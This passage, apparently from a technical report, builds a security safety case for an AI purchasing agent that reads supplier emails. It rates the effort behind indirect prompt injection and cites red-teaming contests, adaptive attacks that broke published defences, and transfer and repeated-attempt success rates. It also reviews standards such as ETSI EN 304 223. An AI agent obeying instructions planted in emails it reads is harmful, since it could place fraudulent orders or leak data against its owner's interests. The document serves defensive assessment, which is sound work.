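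Some of the zero attack success rates look better than they are because they rely on human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), no attack succeeds "by design", partly because the researchers assume that a person would notice and stop any harmful action sent for approval. They found that agents with label checks completed the same share of tasks as a basic agent with 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals, or about 38 to 67 for every 100 the basic agent needed. The study didn't test reviewers, but fewer requests probably make its assumption more realistic, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions.

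The people who wrote the policies for these tests could see what kinds of tasks the agents would do. A real buying department would have to write its policies before it knew every task, so they might block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

### What a safety case can claim

If the purchasing agent relies only on training and classifiers, its safety case can include results only for attacks that somebody tried. Those results don't show that a supplier's email can't trigger an action. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could get direct access to the agent's tools. The safety argument then has to rest on limits that other software enforces, such as the order limit, or on withholding a tool from the agent. If an attacker with full use of the tools could do unacceptable harm, the case fails, however good the classifier's test results are.

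If the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, the owner can make the stronger claim that text in a supplier's email can't make the agent use a tool outside the plan. Reviewers can check this by reading the software that runs the plan and by inserting forbidden tool calls to see whether it blocks them. The claim doesn't cover what the agent writes in a planned email or which figures it puts in a planned order. The owner needs other controls for these, such as taking bank details only from the company's supplier records.

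Labels allow a claim about information, for example that nothing from one supplier's quotation reaches another supplier without a person's approval. The gateway's layers are useful here:

- **L0:** The policy says which data may go to whom and which actions need trusted data.
- **L1:** Every tool call and every other way out of the system goes through the policy check. That includes links and images in the agent's answers, because of EchoLeak.
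- **L2:** The labels are correct, the policy file contains no mistake that opens a bypass, and nobody can change the checking software without permission.

As in the gateway, much of L2 depends on whoever configures the system. If somebody labels a shared mailbox "trusted" because employees use it, the system could let a supplier's email through as if the buyer had written it. Costa and colleagues also assume that the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the case needs evidence of where those came from. The owner should check the descriptions again whenever somebody connects a new tool.

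None of these designs supports a claim that an email's contents are true. For each fact that can change an order, the safety case should name the check that confirms it, such as a lookup in the finance system. If there is no check, the agent should refuse or ask the buyer. If it asks, the safety case depends on the buyer noticing false requests, which the owner can test by occasionally sending fake ones.

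## Rating a prompt injection by the effort it takes

Software outside the model can block some injections whatever the model has read. The purchasing agent's owner relies on the model to resist the rest, and has to state in the safety case how much effort an attacker would need to get past the model. Carmakers score that kind of effort with the attack-potential table in ISO/SAE 21434. The table predates AI agents, but its five factors fit an emailed injection reasonably well.

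### The five factors for an email

Suppose the attacker wants the purchasing agent to place a harmful order, and the agent runs on a commercial model that anyone can rent. The factors then mean roughly this:

- Elapsed time is how long she needs to find a wording that works, including all the failures. Sending the email takes seconds.
- Specialist expertise is her skill at getting round a particular defence. Someone who copies a published text needs none.
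- Knowledge of the item concerns the agent more than the model. Anyone can study the model, but an outsider doesn't know the company's standing instructions, the agent's tools or the order limit.
- Window of opportunity is her access. She can practise on a rented copy of the model for as long as she likes, much as a car thief can buy a spare control unit. The live agent reads only what reaches the buying department, so "easy" fits better than "unlimited".
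- Equipment is usually a laptop, which scores 0. Against a well-defended agent, she may also build a replica of the company's system and rent computing power to test wordings automatically, which is closer to "specialised".

Breier and Hou cite an industry study in which analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. Agents probably increase this disagreement, because one analyst may be thinking of the rented copy and another of the live mailbox.

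### Three ratings of one agent

Here are three invented ratings for the same hardened agent:

| Factor | First attacker, up to six months | First attacker, up to one month | Follower with a published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Specialist expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | restricted: 3 | restricted: 3 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
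| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **31** | **18** | **1** |
| **Attack feasibility** | **very low** | **medium** | **high** |

If the company rates the loss as major, the standard's example matrix gives risk values of 1, 3 and 4.

The first two columns differ only in the owner's estimate of how long an attacker would need, and he has no records to base it on. The other factors matter less, though together they can change a rating. If the attacker needs only a laptop, the totals fall to 27 and 14, and both ratings stay the same. If she also needs no inside knowledge, the totals fall to 24 and 11, and the ratings change to low and high.

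Before scoring an injection, the team should check whether an easier route leads to the same harm. Under Breier and Hou's test, one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. For example, if the agent still copies bank details from emails, a false invoice dominates the injection as a way to steal money. There is no point in rating the injection until the owner fixes that, but it may then be the easiest route left.

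### Finding an attack and repeating it

The gap between 31 and 1 is familiar to people who certify smart cards, such as bank cards. According to Breier and Hou, smart-card certification guidance has separate ratings for *identification*, the effort to create an attack and show that it works, and *exploitation*, the effort to repeat it on another card once the method is known. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, so a carmaker has to choose whether to score the attacker who creates the attack or one who repeats it. Breier and Hou choose the one who repeats it, unless evidence shows that the attacker must redo the preparation for each new unit.

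There is some evidence about how much preparation carries over for AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to plant text that would mislead one of 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan ran the contest with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI companies. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its answer to the user.

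The researchers then reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models worked again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 attacks in the selection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, also worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten less robust models carried over poorly to more robust ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

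Some attacks also carried over between tasks. One participant's 63 successful attacks were nearly identical, and together they covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. This supports the follower's score of 0 for knowledge, because a method that works across so many settings can't depend much on one company's details.

The purchasing agent's owner therefore needs both ratings. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so the first attacker may spend her six months on another company's agent. The owner would then face only the attackers who copy her.

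### Can effort be a single number?

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort against a machine-learning model instead of estimating it. They trained a small image classifier on German road signs, then corrupted half of its training images, which cut its accuracy from 94% to 6%. They recorded 21 steps for the attacker, 1,037 seconds of running time, and the use of 9% of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory on an ordinary desktop computer.

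The study found no defensible way to combine steps, seconds and megabytes, partly because it had no comparable measurements of other attacks. It therefore reported the three separately, with the damage as a fourth value. The classifier also had no defences, and an attacker who can alter the training images has far more access than someone who sends an email. The study doesn't show that a single number is impossible, but it does show that nobody had a measured basis for one.

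The ISO/SAE table avoids the problem by assigning points to each level in advance, which makes unlike things look equal. An expert who needs a month, some inside knowledge and special equipment scores 18. So does a layman with a laptop who keeps trying public methods for six months:

17 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 18.

The owner could probably stop the layman by blocking senders whose emails keep triggering warnings, but this would do little to stop the expert, who does most of her work on a replica. A safety case should therefore list the five scores as well as the total.

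### What testers have measured

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest warning against optimistic ratings. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

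One of the ten was a version of SecAlign, the training method from the email experiment in the previous section. The success rate of attacks against it on the AgentDojo benchmark rose from 2% to 96%. Another defence, MELON, relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. Attackers without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers with it 95%. Keeping MELON's design confidential gave less protection than the 7 points for "confidential" might suggest.

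Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a subset of the tests, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The researchers tested whether a defence can be broken and deliberately ignored how hard that is, so their results can't be used to assign the points for elapsed time.

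The public contests come closer to measuring effort, because they count attempts. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks through planted content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. When tested with a selected set of the attacks, most models failed almost every time within ten tries. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

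In the 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker might do better. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 broke 13 of its 37 scenarios.

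The contest makes a rating of 18 look more realistic than 31 for an agent that relies on a model of that generation. Participants needed weeks rather than months, although there were hundreds of them. To claim the 17 points for six months, an owner would need a test lasting about that long.

Newer models do much better in the tests that their makers publish. These figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report them:

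| Model | Test and publisher | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test, published by Anthropic | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, published by Anthropic | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with added safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, published by Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, published by Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
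| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test, published by Anthropic | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's own tracker | not given | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's own tracker | not given | 94.3% within 15 |

Rows are comparable only within the same test. For example, Opus 4.5's rate per attempt was 0.5% in the contest and 4.7% in the other test, although Gray Swan was behind both. The contest counted every attack anyone tried, while the other test used attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong".

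An agent's resistance to prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but often failed when it operated a computer through its screen. The purchasing agent reads emails and web pages, so its owner should look for results from similar tasks and ignore the coding figure.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but if attacks really succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, about one test of this size in twenty would still find no successes. That calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of what attackers will try, but Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. An owner who cites a low figure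 should find out whether the testers wrote attacks specifically for that model.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every email fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance passes 50% at the 69th email.

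A rate of 1% is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate in tests against an attacker who adapts and combines several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk. Before putting any published rate into the formula, the owner has to know whether it was measured per attempt or per series of attempts. If 1% is the share of targets compromised within 100 tries, it already accounts for repeated attempts.

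Attempts are often not independent. Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% for one attempt would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. For example, suppose attacks succeed 7.5% of the time on 63% of targets and never on the rest. The formula, applied to the easy group only, gives

- after one attempt: 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7%
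- after ten attempts: 0.63 × 54% = 34%
- after 100 attempts: 0.63 × 99.96% = 63%.

This fits all three measurements, although the real mixture is surely less tidy. The average is of little use to the owner if his agent belongs to the easy group, so he has to test that agent on its own tasks.

Attempts are also not independent when an attacker reuses a successful attack, which raises the chance of success. An average attempt on Opus 4.5 in the contest had a 0.5% chance of success, but attacks that had already worked on the robust models worked again at least half the time. At 50%, five emails give a 97% chance of at least one success. As with smart cards, finding an attack and repeating it take different amounts of effort, and here the rates were measured. Finding an attack took about 200 attempts on average, and repeating it takes one or two.

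Attackers can also learn as they go. Successes in the contest grew roughly in proportion to attempts for all models, but for several models the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found an effective strategy and reused it.

The same formula gives the defender's chance of noticing an attack. Suppose every failed email has a 5% chance of making somebody at the company suspicious. After 14 failures, it is more likely than not that somebody has become suspicious, and after 100 it is almost certain. This is a good reason to log and review failed injections, but the calculation only covers attempts on the live agent, because the company doesn't see the attacker practise on a rented copy.

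A limit on incoming mail can raise the attack-potential score by making repeated attempts take longer. Without a limit, 100 emails take less than a day and add no points. If the agent reads at most five emails a day from a new sender, the same 100 take 20 days, which adds 4 points. The gain is small, and the attacker can avoid the delay by using 20 addresses.

### What vulnerability scores leave out

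Security teams often know a flaw by its CVSS score, which runs up to 10. The part that carmakers can use as a feasibility rating, a product of four numbers, gave every physical attack on a car the lowest rating. An injection that arrives by email, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by the user, gets the maximum:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

Rating the complexity as high reduces this to 2.22. None of the four numbers measures months of work or number of attempts, so the attackers who scored 31 and 18 would get the same result.

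CVSS has an optional adjustment for whether a working attack is available. In version 3.1, it lowers the score by at most 9%, so a flaw rated 9.3 would drop to about 8.5. On the attack-potential scale, the availability of a working attack moves the attack on the purchasing agent from very low feasibility to high.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, shows another limit. Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the US vulnerability database scored it 7.5. Both could have given it the maximum for ease of exploitation and differed only in their judgement of the damage, so a reader who compared the two totals might wrongly conclude that the scorers disagreed about how hard the attack was.

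OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has been working on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a score for AI agents. It starts from the CVSS score and adds features of the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. These features matter because the same flaw is far more dangerous in an agent that can place orders than in one that only summarises emails. But they mainly affect how much harm a successful attack does, so an owner still needs a separate estimate of how hard the attack is. CVSS and OWASP scores seem most useful for deciding which flaw to fix first, while attack potential is better suited to a safety case because rating it requires the owner to describe the attacker.

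### When a rating expires

A car's attack ratings may have to last for a decade or more. Breier and Hou list three events that should prompt a team to revisit a decision about a hardware attack: a change to the architecture or to the attackers the team considers, a new secret or security decision in the system, and a published attack on the same family of components. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent events are a new model, a new tool or source of text, and a published injection against a similar model.

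The transfer results help the owner judge which published attacks matter. The owner should reassess the rating after an attack succeeds against one of the most robust models, even if a different company makes the agent's model. If the agent uses a robust model, an attack that has only succeeded against a weak open model is less urgent.

Model changes alone will often reopen ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later, on 9 November. A newer model may well be more robust, but the owner can't reuse the old test results as evidence for it.

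A rating also needs an expiry date, because attackers don't announce what they find and an owner who only waits for events may re-rate too late. EchoLeak became public about five months after its discovery, so an owner who relied on publications would have had an outdated rating all that time. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter because fixed tests go out of date, and three months seems a reasonable initial limit for an agent that strangers can email.

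AI systems that write attacks may shorten that period. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a model trained to find weaknesses in OpenAI's other models so that the company could fix them before wider release. OpenAI says its latest models had already "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning those tests no longer distinguish one good model from another.

Suppose an attacker had a tool of that kind. She might need a week instead of six months, and moderate skill instead of expertise. The tool might count as bespoke equipment, so the first attacker's score of 31 would become

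1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 7 = 15,

which is medium. If the tool became as easy to rent as the model itself, equipment would score 0 and the total would be 8, which is high. Nothing about the agent would have changed.

These numbers are guesses, and the same tools help defenders, who can run them before an attacker does. In 2025, people still did better than the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used, so testing with such a tool does not replace skilled testers. But an owner who gives a first attacker 17 points for time should state which tools the attacker is assumed to lack, and change the rating as soon as the attacker could rent them.

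## AI cybersecurity baselines as evidence: ETSI EN 304 223 and its counterparts

Rating a prompt injection takes skilled testers, and the rating may be valid for only three months. A company selling AI agents may instead offer a cheaper statement that its product meets a baseline, a published minimum set of security requirements. The main European baseline for AI is ETSI EN 304 223.

### From a British code to a European standard

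The standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). According to the code's introduction, AI needs its own rules because it brings risks that other software doesn't. These include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious examples in a model's training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach a model through the content it reads.

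The government always meant the code to become an international standard. It sent the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. In April 2025, ETSI published a version called TS 104 223. It has 13 principles, which expand into 72 items that a company can track (ETSI, 2025).

A revised text became a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The UK government (2025) had promised to update its code to match ETSI's text, so a supplier should eventually be able to meet both with the same work.

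EN 304 223 is a European standard, so companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or a law refers to it. The Estonian standards body's page for the Estonian edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. By contrast, a carmaker has to satisfy UN Regulation 155 to sell a car.

### What the standard requires, and of whom

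ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sorts the principles into five phases of a system's life:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of AI threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
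| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains numbered provisions. Those with "shall" are requirements, and those with "should" are recommendations.

Most duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who deploy it. Data custodians, who control permissions for the data, have a smaller share. One organisation can hold several roles. The purchasing agent's owner is a system operator, and probably also a developer if his staff connected a rented model to the company's email and ordering software. The firm that trained the model is a developer too, and the buyer is an end-user.

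If a developer finds a threat it can't resolve, it has to tell the operator, who has to tell the users. For the purchasing agent, this should give the owner a written statement from the model's maker that planted text can still mislead the model. He can attach it to his safety case as the reason for limiting the agent by other means.

ETSI EN 304 223 has no role for the attacker who emails a quotation, and it mentions her kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, only in the introduction. Its definition of an adversarial attack, an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, is wide enough to include indirect prompt injection. But the provision on analysing threats gives data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about the training data as its examples. Another provision recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users unintended influence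 over the system, but doesn't mention strangers whose text the model reads.

The standard doesn't mention AI agents either, but ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which explains the provisions of the April version one by one, does. It warns that attackers can coerce systems that choose their own actions, and it tells companies to test for injections hidden in uploaded PDF files. One less helpful example rates indirect injection as a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. Copilot also summarised internal documents, and EchoLeak worked because Copilot could read an outsider's email at the same time. An owner should therefore base the rating on everything the agent can read and do.

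ETSI's committee seems to be turning its attention to AI agents. The programme for ETSI's October 2026 security conference includes a talk by the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, on EN 304 223 as a baseline for "addressing agentic AI" (ETSI, 2026).

### Three provisions applied to the purchasing agent

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It doesn't specify an attacker, a period of time or an acceptable failure rate, though it sounds like the strongest claim in the standard. A strict reading would probably exclude every agent that relies on a current model to resist injections, since testers still get some attacks past the best models, while a loose reading would allow any agent with a few defences.

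ETSI's guide points to the looser reading. It suggests that a company analyse the threats, choose standard controls, link each control to a test, and plan for incidents. If the purchasing agent's owner did all this, his records would show that somebody had considered a planted email and chosen defences against it, but not that the defences work.

For a chatbot, the guide also recommends validating inputs to prevent prompt injection. Input validation works for the aircraft gateway's file-transfer messages because they have a fixed format, but a supplier's email can contain almost any sentence. The owner could instead validate the fields he extracts from the email, such as prices and quantities.

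Whoever writes the safety case can make the provision useful by adding the missing details, which gives a tester a specific claim to try to disprove. For example, the claim might be that someone who can email the buying department, and who practises on the same model for a month, can't get an order placed with a supplier outside the company's records.

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems be limited to what it needs to function, and that their risks be assessed. A list of the agent's permissions, checked against the settings of the file store, the mail server and the ordering software, is direct evidence of these limits. If the agent's account can't delete files or change a supplier's bank details, no email can make the agent do so.

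The provision does not prevent the harm an attacker can do with permissions the agent needs. The purchasing agent has to read strangers' emails, look at competing quotations and send mail, which is enough to leak a quotation. ETSI's guide suggests asking what would happen if the agent used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. The owner might then let the agent send mail only to addresses in the supplier records. That would stop an attacker from using an outside address, but it would not stop a registered supplier from getting a rival's prices. Preventing that requires checking which information goes to whom, as FIDES does with its labels.

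Limits can also be too narrow in what they count. Suppose the agent may spend €500 per order, with no cap on the number of orders. An attacker who gets it to place 100 orders in one day costs the company €50,000. A daily cap of €5,000 would limit the loss to that amount. A reviewer who checked only the limit per order could conclude that the company had met the provision with or without the daily cap.

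**Testing (provision 5.2.5-1).** Developers must ensure that the models and systems they release have been tested as part of a security assessment. Operators must also test before deployment, and the standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

Meeting this provision proves that a test took place, but the provision has no pass mark. An agent that obeyed one planted email in ten could satisfy it if its owner had recorded the result and accepted the risk. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, as with the browser tests of Opus 5. If none of 300 planted emails succeeds, the true attack success rate could still be nearly 1%, which is high enough to matter when an attacker can send 100 emails.

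In the guide's chatbot example, the company adds planted PDFs to its annual penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. Annual testing may be too infrequent, because the model's maker may replace the model within a few months. The standard does require companies to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and it recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version. The owner should ask the model's maker which updates it counts as major.

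### How anyone checks conformity

EN 304 223 refers to TS 104 216 for guidance on assessing whether a system meets the standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. In July, it wasn't among the four documents on the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, but this is only weak evidence that ETSI hadn't published it, because the page shows a selection.

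Without a shared method, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, especially on the "withstand" provision. A supplier's claim to meet the standard is therefore weak evidence until the owner knows who assessed the product, what they examined and how they decided.

ETSI has already published a security baseline for consumer devices such as smart doorbells, along with a companion specification for testing against it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, Germany's federal cybersecurity office said that the companion made test results comparable. A tester can simply check whether a doorbell has a default password, but a similar method for AI systems would have to specify which prompt injections to try and how often to renew them. Otherwise, suppliers could prepare for a fixed list of attacks.

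In January 2026, ETSI (2026) introduced another specification, TS 104 008, for continuous, automated assessment of AI systems, because occasional audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. Automated checks work well for permissions. A script could compare the purchasing agent's settings with the approved list every night and report any difference. It could also resend old injections, but people or other tools would still have to write new ones.

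### American profiles, overlays and agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on several documents that could serve a similar purpose. Its Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A profile helps an organisation set priorities across its whole security programme. It could lead the purchasing agent's owner to monitor what the agent does, but it can't show whether a particular email would get through the agent's defences.

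Control overlays, which select and adapt controls from a catalogue for one kind of system, are closer to what the owner needs. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI based on SP 800-53, the same catalogue that Bloomfield and colleagues mapped to their device case. Two of the five proposed overlays covered single AI agents and several agents working together. A finished single-agent overlay could turn "least privilege" into specific settings for tools, memory and approvals. The owner could then link each control to a claim, as in the device case, but would still have to test whether the control stops an attack.

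The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, deals with agents directly. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing them and named indirect prompt injection among the risks. In February it launched an initiative to encourage standards for agents, including standards for how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. Better identification would help the purchasing agent confirm that a message came from the finance department, but it wouldn't help with a malicious quotation from a genuine supplier.

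In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, also reported an experiment on AgentDojo with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, which the testers had developed against that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. But an owner who had cited the 11% figure in a safety case would have been badly wrong within weeks, without any change to the agent.

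### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is a legal requirement, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that buys office supplies is unlikely to be one. Providers must make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting the systems' weaknesses. The article lists several types of attack, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, though planted text that changes what an agent does seems to fit the general wording.

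A guide to these requirements from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, covers resistance to "alterations of use" separately, with specific measures for it. This separation makes sense for agents, because an attacker can misuse one without breaking into any computer.

The article doesn't specify how much resilience is enough. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Once the European Commission has formally cited a standard, regulators presume that systems following it meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised European standards organisations, have been drafting the cybersecurity standard as prEN 18282. EN 304 223 has no listed connection to the Act, so meeting it doesn't bring this presumption, although much of the work may be reusable.

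EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) describes a related standard that is already available. It covers providers' quality management systems, the procedures by which a company organises and checks its work. A provider could follow those procedures carefully and still sell an agent that obeys instructions planted in the text it reads, so the missing cybersecurity standard matters more for this attack.

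Assessment may also be a weak point. Jacobs and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the Act borrows procedures from other product laws and that the resulting risk classes don't adequately reflect risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

### AI near machinery

The joint government guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, is stricter about what AI should do. Agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They advise plant owners to consider whether AI is the right tool, keep people responsible for decisions, and prepare ways to fail safely. They also strongly advise against letting language models make safety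 decisions.

EN 304 223 covers whether a permission is necessary for the system's function. The joint guidance also covers whether the system should have that function at all. At a refinery like the one attacked with the Triton malware, an agent that summarises maintenance emails might be useful. If it could also change the safety controllers, a planted email could do what the attackers spent at least a year trying to do. Withholding that function is better evidence against such an attack than any test of the model. The guidance is voluntary, and the owner still has to check that no other connection lets the agent reach the controllers indirectly.

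The functional-safety documents on AI give attackers only limited coverage. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on using AI in safety functions, discusses malicious inputs and some ways to reduce their effect, but contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, and a safety team should check how the published text handles attacks before relying on it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and concentrates on wrong outputs, design errors and hardware faults, so carmakers have to rely mainly on ISO/SAE 21434 for guidance on attacks. None of these documents replaces a security analysis of an agent that reads emails from strangers.

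### Following a process and stopping an attack

The triangle in Bloomfield and colleagues' device case consisted of compliance, the device's behaviour and the search for vulnerabilities. Compliance evidence shows that people did certain work, such as training staff, analysing threats, keeping an inventory or running a test. Effectiveness evidence shows what happens when someone attacks. It might be a record of a skilled team's failed attacks, or a review showing that the ordering software rejects any supplier outside the approved list.

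EN 304 223 warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. This is more cautious than the ETSI (2026) announcement of the standard, in which Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, said the work behind it lets organisations place "full confidence" in the resilience and security of AI systems.

There are better arguments for taking compliance seriously. Many attacks succeed because of ordinary neglect, such as the keys left in the programming position at the Saudi plant. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the consumer-device baseline as protection against elementary attacks, such as guessing an easy password, and stopping those is worthwhile even if experts can still get in. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has argued that AI is essentially software, so general security-management standards can reduce some of its risks, although they have limits. Compliance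 can also help with attacks that no tester has thought of. An owner with logs and a rehearsed plan can discover a new injection and switch the agent off, whatever technique the injection uses.

Aircraft software is another precedent. Even for the most critical functions, regulators accept evidence that developers met DO-178C's objectives instead of requiring a failure rate.

The precedent is weaker for prompt injection. In ordinary software, careful development removes mistakes that attackers could exploit, but no known process removes a language model's tendency to act on text it reads. The best measurements are also a reason not to trust the process. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, even though those developers had done the testing that a baseline would ask for. EN 304 223 is also too new for anyone to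 have shown that companies meeting it suffer fewer successful attacks.

The weight compliance deserves therefore depends on the claim. A reviewer needs little evidence beyond access settings and change records to accept that only two named people can change the agent's standing instructions. But if the claim is that a supplier's email can't cause a harmful order, a certificate adds very little to a test or a hard limit in other software.

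A reviewer can test any document by asking whether it would look different if the attack worked. A permissions list would look different if the attack needs a permission that the agent lacks, but a staff training record would look the same either way. The standard's requirement to log system and user actions produces both kinds of evidence. An empty log shows only that logging is switched on, but if the owner regularly sends fake malicious quotations to the live agent, the log shows which ones the agent obeyed.

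## A security-informed safety case for one AI agent

Certificates and permissions lists support only part of the safety case for the purchasing agent, and its owner has to build the rest. The outline below does this for a fictional company that buys office supplies, using invented limits and sums.

The agent may place orders of up to €500 each and €5,000 a day. In the original design it can also edit supplier records, including the bank details that the accounts department uses to pay invoices.

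### Classing failures by their effect

Aviation's severity classes don't fit the agent as they stand, because a wrong order of printer paper is unlikely to kill anyone. The owner therefore redefines them:

- **Minor:** the company loses up to €500, or staff lose a day.
- **Major:** the company loses up to €10,000, or a business secret of similar value.
- **Hazardous:** the company loses more than €10,000, leaks people's private data, or harms another company.
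- **Catastrophic:** the company may go bankrupt, or somebody may die.

| Failure condition | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The company buys up to €500 of goods it doesn't need | Minor |
| Run of wrong orders | Ten such orders in a day cost €5,000 | Major |
| Leaked quotation | A supplier learns a rival's prices | Major |
| Leaked personal file | Employees' details reach an outsider | Hazardous |
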